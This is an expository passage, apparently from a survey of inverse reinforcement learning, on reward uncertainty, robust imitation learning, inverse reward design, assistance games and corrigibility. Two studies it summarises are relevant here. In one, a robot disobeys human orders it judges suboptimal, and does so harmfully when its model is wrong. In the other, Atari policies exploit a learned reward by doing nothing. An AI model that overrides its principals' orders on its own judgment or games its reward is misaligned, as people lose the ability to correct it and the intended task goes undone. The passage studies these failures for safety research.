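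### Asking about neglected features

A person who is concentrating on keeping a cup of coffee upright may pass a laptop at very different distances each time and still care about the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own rationality. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

where φ is the total of a feature along the trajectory, θ is its true weight, and β is how consistently the person attends to it. Only the product of β and θ affects behaviour, so the demonstrations can't reveal whether the person neglected a feature (low β) or didn't care about it (low θ). The careless courier's penalty of 2 is such a product, a true weight of 20 times a rationality of 0.1.

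Their robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies across demonstrations. People who attend to a feature tend to keep it within a narrow range. What counts as narrow depends on the feature, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who attend to it and others who ignore it, for comparison. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations focused on that feature. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it assumes a high β for the named feature and a low β for the rest, and it assumes the reverse for the original demonstrations.

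Merker and colleagues first tested this with a simulated arm that carried a cup across a table. The four features were the distances to a laptop, a person and the table, and how upright the cup was. The robot received 10 demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, followed by up to five targeted ones. With one neglected feature, the method recovered more reward than asking about features at random, and nearly as much as a version that knew which feature was neglected. With two, it still did better than asking at random, but how much better varied between pairs of features.

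Neglecting the distance to the table did little harm, because paths that did well on the other three features often did well on this one too. The simulated demonstrators also followed the model of attention that the method assumes, so the test favoured the method.

A user study tested three ways of asking for demonstrations, with 12 people teaching a real robot arm. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features under each way of asking. The table shows how much these additional demonstrations changed the normalised true reward.

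| How the robot asked | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Without guidance | −0.018 |
| After showing its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| By naming the neglected feature | +0.021 |

Only naming the feature helped, and the gain depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When the robot treated all demonstrations alike, the ones it requested by naming a feature lowered the reward by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Naming a feature may therefore help mainly by giving the robot information about what the person is attending to, rather than by getting people to give much better demonstrations. People didn't find the named-feature condition significantly less work, and only five of the 12 preferred it.

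The study also did not test the detection step, because the robot always named the right feature. Some people misunderstood its request, because naming a feature doesn't specify what the robot needs to learn about it. When the robot said it was uncertain about the laptop, some participants kept the cup as far away as possible, while others moved closer to demonstrate a safe working distance.

### What the robot never asks about

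High variation is an unreliable sign of neglect. A courier who ignores the patients completely and never errs in weighing minutes and lawn would take E every day. The ward feature would have the same value on every trip, so the method would have no variation to flag. The same is true if no demonstrated route goes near the ward. Merker and colleagues mention features that stay constant in training as one cause of the problem, but their test for high variation doesn't detect such features.

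A designer can find some of these gaps by comparing the options the expert had. If a listed feature had the same value in every option, its weight can't have influenced any choice, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about it. This check would flag the ward before E opened. The check should cover all the available options, not just the chosen ones, because an expert who could have entered the ward and always refused has provided evidence about it.

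Features that aren't on the candidate list are harder to find. Merker and colleagues assume that someone has supplied a list that includes every relevant feature. They note that language models can now help produce such lists, and in some of their simulations they used GPT-5.2 to remove irrelevant features. Their prompt told the model to reject a feature if it was unclear whether it would meaningfully affect behaviour. This spares people unnecessary questions, but it is a risky default when an omission could be dangerous. If neither the designer nor the language model thinks of the ward, the robot will not ask about it.

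### Information missing from the records

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) studies cases where the expert could see something the records omit. In its example, doctors give one treatment to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and another to everyone else. If the data omit blood pressure, standard IRL infers that the second treatment is better and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes, although it is equally possible that every decision was right.

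The method assumes that the experts chose nearly optimally and looks for the least missing information that would make this true. It first fits a single reward to all the records. It then keeps this reward fixed and gives each trajectory its own adjustment, which raises or lowers the reward of particular actions in particular situations. A penalty keeps the adjustments as small as possible, and their average size measures how much information may be missing.

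Benac and colleagues tested this by hiding different amounts of information from the learner. They used navigation tasks in which a hidden fact determined which way the expert turned. They also used simulated cancer data and intensive-care data from real patients with low blood pressure.

| Task | What the learner could observe | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Position, but not the one hidden fact | 1.2 |
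| Navigation, two turns | Position, but not the one hidden fact | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns | Position, but not the two hidden facts | 2.7 |
| Cancer treatment | All but one weak predictor | 0.54 |
| Cancer treatment | Time and two tissue measurements | 0.91 |
| Cancer treatment | Time only | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and some weak predictors | 13.56 |
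| Intensive care | Time only | 13.66 |

The measure depended on how useful the missing information was rather than on how many variables were missing. A missing fact that determined two turns needed about the same adjustment as one that determined a single turn. In intensive care, adding weak predictors hardly changed the adjustment, while adding all the recorded variables cut it by more than half. In the cancer simulator, the adjustments were largest at the times when standard IRL predicted the treatment worst, which could help researchers decide what to record.

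With all the recorded variables, standard IRL matched 63 per cent of the clinicians' actions in intensive care, and the adjustments raised this to 89 per cent. The method fits each patient's adjustments to the same actions it is tested on, so the higher figure doesn't show that it could predict the treatment of new patients. The remaining adjustment of 5.63 might reflect things clinicians noticed at the bedside but nobody recorded. It might also reflect clinicians' mistakes or disagreements, which the method would count as missing information because it assumes experts choose well.

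A small adjustment can also hide an important omission. For the courier who uses E only when the ward is empty, standard IRL gives E a cost of 8.2 and B a cost of 9. An adjustment of just over 0.8 on the days when the courier takes B is enough to make every trip optimal, but the true cost of E changes by 20 when patients are present.

Benac and colleagues don't try to recover the missing information, and they warn that their method may be difficult to use when the records contain many variables. The method also relies on experts acting differently in situations that look the same in the data. If the ward had been empty throughout the demonstrations, the courier would have taken E every day. The learner could have fit those choices without any adjustments, and it would have kept sending the cart through the ward after the patients returned.

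## Can an agent that is unsure of the reward act safely?

In most of the examples so far, the learner settles on one reward and the cart maximises it. Early stopping limits the damage by ending the optimisation before that reward is fully maximised. A learner can also assign probabilities to many candidate rewards and choose behaviour that does well enough under all the likely ones. This protects people only if the probabilities are roughly right.

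### A probability for every reward

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced, starts from a prior over rewards and updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior probability of a reward R. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability under the behavioural model that an expert with that reward would have produced the demonstrations D. Multiplying the two for each reward and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, P(R | D). *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses the Boltzmann formula as its behavioural model, so its likelihood is the product of the formula's probabilities for all the recorded actions.

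Suppose the cart's w is 0.5, 1 or 1.5, each equally likely at first, and the courier follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

| w | Chance of A, B, C | Posterior after one trip along B | Posterior after 5 trips along A, 14 along B and 1 along C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6%, 47%, 47% | 28% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 | 26%, 71%, 4% | 42% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 | 50%, 50%, 0.1% | 30% | 0.7% |

One trip along B is weak evidence about w. The five trips along A nearly rule out w = 0.5, and the single trip along C is strong evidence against w = 1.5, because that trip is 28 times as likely if w is 1 as it is if w is 1.5.

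Most tasks have too many possible rewards to list, so an algorithm samples them. It takes a random walk through the reward weights and spends more time where the posterior is higher. The method is slow because it must compute the best behaviour under a new reward at each step.

A posterior over rewards doesn't by itself make an agent cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in an appendix to their work on inverse reward design that maximising the expected reward is the same as maximising the average of the candidate rewards. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, a cart that maximises the expected reward behaves exactly as if it knew that w was 1. To use its uncertainty, the agent has to give extra weight to the bad cases.

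Here are the regrets for that range of w after the fence comes down and route D opens:

| Route | Average regret | Regret exceeded 5% of the time | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05 | 2.4 | 3 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 3.05 | 5.7 | 6 |
| D | 4.05 | 8.5 | 9 |

Compared with the best route, B does worst when w is 0.5, where it costs 8 and D costs 7. D does worst when w is 1.5, where it costs 19 and the best route costs 10. A cautious cart therefore takes B, although it can't rule out that D is best.

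### A bound on the loss

Brown and Niekum turn this kind of reasoning into a bound on how much a policy might lose. The policy can come from anywhere, including another IRL algorithm. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw many rewards from the posterior.
2. Calculate the policy's regret under each one.
3. Sort the regrets and read off a high quantile, such as the value that 95 per cent of them don't exceed. Finance uses the same measure under the name value at risk.
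4. Move a little further up the list, because a limited sample may misplace the quantile.

For a sample of N rewards, a quantile α and 95 per cent confidence, the last step picks the regret in position

Nα + 1.645 × √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½

rounded up. With 1,000 rewards and α = 0.95, this is the 961st regret instead of the 950th. The confidence level allows only for the luck of the sample. It doesn't allow for a wrong prior or a wrong behavioural model.

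Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9 by 9 grids with eight types of terrain, where 30 per cent of moves went sideways. They scaled the weights so that their absolute values added up to 1. For policies from a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, they compared the bound with an earlier guarantee by Syed and Schapire:

| Method | Bound after 1 demonstration | After 5 | After 9 | How often the bound held |
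|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire's guarantee | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

On this scale, with γ = 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10, so the older guarantee is uninformative after nine demonstrations. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the new bound after one. However, the older guarantee has to hold for every reward, while the new one covers only rewards that are likely under the posterior.

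The second test was whether the bound could rank three driving policies after a single demonstration of safe driving. The demonstrator changed lanes at random, stayed on the road and never hit another car.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from feature matching | 95% quantile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
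| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

Feature matching ranked the safe policy last because it penalised the large difference in lanes more than the difference in collisions, which happened on fewer steps. The Bayesian bound ranked the policies correctly because the demonstrator's individual choices showed that lanes didn't matter and collisions did.

### Scaling up to video games

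Sampling rewards with a random walk is impractical if each step requires hours of reinforcement learning. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* with a method called Bayesian REX. Like T-REX, it learns from ranked demonstrations, so the likelihood depends only on how a reward scores the recorded trajectories. A neural network first learns 64 features from the recordings. The method then freezes the features and samples only their weights. It drew 100,000 rewards in about five minutes on a laptop, whereas ordinary Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours for one.

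Brown and colleagues tested it on five Atari games, using 12 ranked demonstrations per game and hiding the score. Policies trained on the average sampled reward beat the best demonstration in every game. In Breakout, the policy scored 391 points and the best demonstration scored 32.

They then used the samples to look for policies that exploit the learned reward, such as one that does nothing. In Beam Rider, this policy survives until the emulator times out, collecting a little learned reward at every step while its true score stays at zero. The table compares it with a partly trained policy that plays the game. For Breakout, the table also includes a policy trained on the single most probable reward.

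| Game | Policy | Average predicted reward | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing scores highest on average, but its low 5th percentile shows that it is risky. In Breakout, the best player looks the most dangerous when judged by the 5th percentile. It destroyed layers of bricks that no demonstrator had reached, so the learner had no evidence that hitting them was good. Brown and colleagues added one recording of this player, ranked above the original demonstrations, and one of a policy that does nothing, ranked below them. The 5th percentile then rose to 289.1 for the best player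 and fell to −13.5 for the policy that does nothing. The low percentiles helped identify what to ask a person, but someone still had to supply the right ranking.

### How much caution?

A quantile of regret is unaffected by the size of any regret beyond it. For example, the route through the hospital ward, E, costs 5 if entering the ward is harmless and 25 if it isn't. If the learner knows that w is 1 and gives a 4 per cent probability to the penalty of 20, E has an expected cost of 5.8, against 9 for B. E's 95 per cent quantile of regret is zero, because E is the best route in 96 per cent of cases, so both measures favour E.

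Conditional value at risk looks at the average of the worst cases instead. The worst 5 per cent for E consist of 4 per cent at a cost of 25 and 1 per cent at a cost of 5, which average 21. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine this measure with the ordinary average. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

λ × (average reward) + (1 − λ) × (average reward in the worst cases)

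where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that a person sets. For the cart, E is the better choice only if λ is above 0.79. When the dynamics are known and the task has finitely many states and actions, the best policy is the solution to a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous tasks with unknown dynamics.

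In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Replacing them was expensive, and the cost of leaving them alone was usually low but occasionally enormous. With λ = 1, the factory never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so in younger ones. Values in between gave up a little average reward and greatly improved the worst cases.

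The cautious choice also depends on whether the agent judges an option's cost by itself or against the cost of the best alternative. If w could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, a cart that minimised its highest possible cost would take A, which always costs 10, because B could cost 11. A cart that minimised its highest possible regret would still take B, because its worst regret is 1, compared with 3 for A.

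Brown and colleagues found a similar difference on a grid of white and red cells. The only demonstration avoided red but didn't show how bad red was. The policy with the best worst-case reward took a short cut through a red cell, because white cells might be bad too and the short cut crossed fewer of them. A policy chosen by comparing its reward with the demonstrator's avoided red completely. Someone who hears that a robot is "robust" might expect it to avoid red, when it could instead take the short cut. The researchers warn that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety, and that its policies may not match people's intuitions about what is safe.

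### When to stop asking for demonstrations

A robot can use the same bounds to decide when it has seen enough demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot stop when the 95 per cent quantile of its regret falls below a chosen limit. They measure regret as a share of the gap between the best policy and random behaviour, so a person can set the limit as a percentage.

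A simpler rule is to stop when new demonstrations no longer change the policy. This fails if the demonstrations keep repeating the same information, as the courier's trips along B do. Another rule is to hold back some demonstrations and check that the learned policy reproduces them, but this leaves fewer to learn from. In simulations on grids and a driving task, the Bayesian rule was nearly always right about whether the limit had been reached, and it needed at least 25 per cent fewer demonstrations than the hold-back rule. The rule based on an unchanging policy was much less accurate. When the robot could choose where to receive a demonstration, the Bayesian rule needed about 13 per cent fewer demonstrations.

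Trinh and colleagues then asked 11 people to teach a simulated robot. The people made suboptimal choices in 14 per cent of demonstrations on the grid and 8 per cent in the driving task.

| Stopping rule | Share of grid states shown | Share of driving states shown | Average rating out of 5, grid and driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian bound | 22% | 25% | 4.3, 4.2 |
| Stable policy | 45% | 69% | 3.5, 3.0 |
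| Demonstrations held back | 64% | 60% | 4.0, 4.0 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. The Bayesian rule also needed over 60 per cent fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated teacher, which picked states at random, possibly because people chose more informative states.

The robot can't use this rule to find out that its list of features is incomplete. Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the person use the same features. A cart without a feature for the ward would soon become confident about minutes and lawn and stop asking.

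### Treating a written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design applies the same caution to rewards that engineers write by hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer with true weights w and a particular training environment in mind writes down the weights v with a probability proportional to

exp(β × true reward that a robot following v would earn in the training environment)

Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true weights. In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations. The more the robot trusts the designer, the larger β is.

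Suppose an engineer writes a reward for a campus with no hospital, with a penalty equal to minutes + metres travelled. Adding any penalty for entering a ward would have led to the same behaviour there, so its absence is no evidence that wards are harmless. If a robot that can represent whether a route enters a ward later finds route E, which passes through one, its posterior still includes large penalties for entering. If the robot plans for the worst of these, it avoids the ward.

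The experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a grid called Lavaland. The designer expected dirt, grass and a target, and wrote a reward for a training map that was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava. A robot that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It did so even when it had no indicator for lava and received only 50 raw measurements of each square, because the measurements from lava were unfamiliar. Both robots did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that could only label a square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

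The same method helped when two sensors that had always matched in training gave conflicting readings. One sensor read lava as the target, and the other read it as grass. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors recognised.

The robot also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and the cart would likewise avoid a new paved short cut that everyone wanted it to use. They expect the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions, much as a robot can ask for demonstrations of a neglected feature. Their simple model of the designer treats errors in writing the reward as random, and they leave systematic errors to later work.

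### Learning while helping

An assistance game lets the agent keep learning from the person while it acts. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward. The robot starts with a prior over possible rewards and updates it as it watches the person. Its best plan may be to wait, to do something harmless or to give the person a chance to reveal more.

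The person can also plan for this. Suppose w is either 0.7 or 1.3, and B will close tomorrow. A courier working alone takes B today in both cases, so the cart learns almost nothing about whether to take A or C tomorrow. But a courier whose w is 1.3 could take A today, giving up only 0.4 in reward. This would show that the lawn matters and prevent a trip along C, which would earn 4.4 less than A. Even a cart that doesn't expect to be taught would triple the odds of w = 1.3 against w = 0.7 if it assumes β = 1.

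Such games are hard to solve because each player's best action depends on how the other will interpret it. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation needed by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. This let them solve larger games, in which the person taught the robot, the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching, and the person ended up with more reward.

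*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a robot that acts as if it were alone leaves a person unable to correct it. One block is stacked on another, and the person and the robot will each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. A tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

Someone working alone towards the wide shape always adds a side block, while someone who wants the tall shape chooses either position with equal probability. If the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is b, its probability after seeing a side block is

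2b ÷ (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this is only one third, so the robot adds a block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have completed the tall shape from the side. A person who wants the wide shape can't get it when b is below one third.

The person can solve the problem by teaching, without losing any reward. They add a side block for the wide shape and a top block for the tall one, and the robot reads the choice as a signal. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, in the limit of perfect rationality, one round of this reasoning is enough for optimal play whenever every goal has its own signal and sending it loses no reward.

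The robot's new interpretation creates its own risk, because the person may not be teaching. Someone who wants the tall shape but isn't teaching places the first block at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the wide shape. Milli and Dragan's experiment suggests that many people would behave like this. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot which responds strongly to people's actions gives them more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This helps people who work with the robot repeatedly and learn how it interprets their actions, but it doesn't help someone on the first attempt.

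*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a person and an assistant could develop such a code through practice. In each round, the person has a private preference, which may change from round to round, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds. Even with only 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of plans, so the players can't try them all.

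The researchers give efficient algorithms with which the two players earn, on average over time, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of plans would have earned. The total shortfall from this level over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), so reducing the average shortfall to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds, or about 100 times as many if the players agree on a shared code at the start. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal.

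The guarantee requires that the assistant learn the true reward after each round and that the person follow the algorithm designed for people. IRL usually meets neither condition. A cart could meet the first if someone reported the true reward after every trip, accounting for any damage to the lawn.

### Confident in the wrong reward

All of these methods measure uncertainty with the posterior, and the posterior depends on the likelihood. If the likelihood is wrong, more data can make the agent more certain of a false reward.

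The hurried courier, who mistakenly counts each minute double, shows how this happens. Suppose the learner initially treats every w between 0 and 2 as equally likely and assumes the courier makes random mistakes with β = 2, the value that fits this courier best. In a month, the courier takes B 15 times and C 15 times. The posterior then centres on w = 0.5 and puts more than 99.9 per cent probability on w being below 0.6.

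When the fence comes down, D is the best route under nearly every reward the learner still considers plausible, so the 95 and 99 per cent quantiles of its regret are zero. Brown and Niekum's bound therefore certifies D, the stopping rule ends the demonstrations, and BROIL with a 95 per cent worst-case level chooses D at every λ. But D's true regret is 4. The courier's data removed the uncertainty that had kept the cart safe earlier, when it had only a range of 0.5 to 1.5 for w and would have taken B.

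Brown and Niekum tested a milder case. Their demonstrator acted at random 20 per cent of the time, and they varied the β that the learner assumed. The bound was highly accurate for values above 1 and up to 10. With β = 50, the learner treated the mistakes as deliberate choices, and the bound often fell below the true loss. Trinh and colleagues found that their robot wrongly declared itself ready in fewer than 5 per cent of cases when less than about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Such errors became more common above that level. These mistakes were random, unlike the courier's hurry.

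### Can the agent notice?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in every round and decides whether to follow it. The robot infers the person's reward from the orders and takes the action that seems best. If its model is right, acting on the posterior mean of the reward earns, on average, at least as much as obeying, and more if the person makes mistakes. As the robot learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are optimal.

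This independence can be harmful when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often and could earn less reward than one that simply followed orders. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still learned to do better than pure obedience. Milli and colleagues conclude that including too many features is far safer than including too few.

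They also found that a fully Bayesian robot can be more fragile than a simpler one. A robot that picks the reward weights under which the orders are most probable takes the same actions whatever level of human rationality, β, it assumes, because a wrong β only rescales its estimate. For a robot that uses the posterior mean, β also determines how strongly the orders count relative to the prior, so a wrong value can change its actions.

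A robot can sometimes detect misspecification. For almost any single order, some set of weights makes that order the best choice, so the simpler robot should nearly always agree with a person's first order. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey for ten rounds and check, for each order, whether it would have agreed if that order had been the first. If it disagreed too often, it assumed that its model was missing features and kept obeying. In simulations, this robot earned more than one without the check when features were missing, and as much when none were.

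The cart could detect the missing ward this way. If a courier orders B while E is open, no weights on minutes and lawn make B strictly the best route, so the order fails the check. The check would not detect the hurry, because some weights make B best and others make C best, so each of the hurried courier's usual orders looks reasonable. Obedience wouldn't help much either, because this courier would usually order D.

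A more promising remedy is to make the learner unsure of the behavioural model as well as the reward. If it allows that the courier may count each minute as anything from one to two minutes, w can again be anywhere between about 0.5 and 1. Over that range, the worst regret is 4 for D and 1 for B, so a cart that minimises its worst regret takes B. But if a courier isn't in a hurry and w really is 0.5, the cart loses 1 on every trip, and watching the courier for longer will never make it switch.
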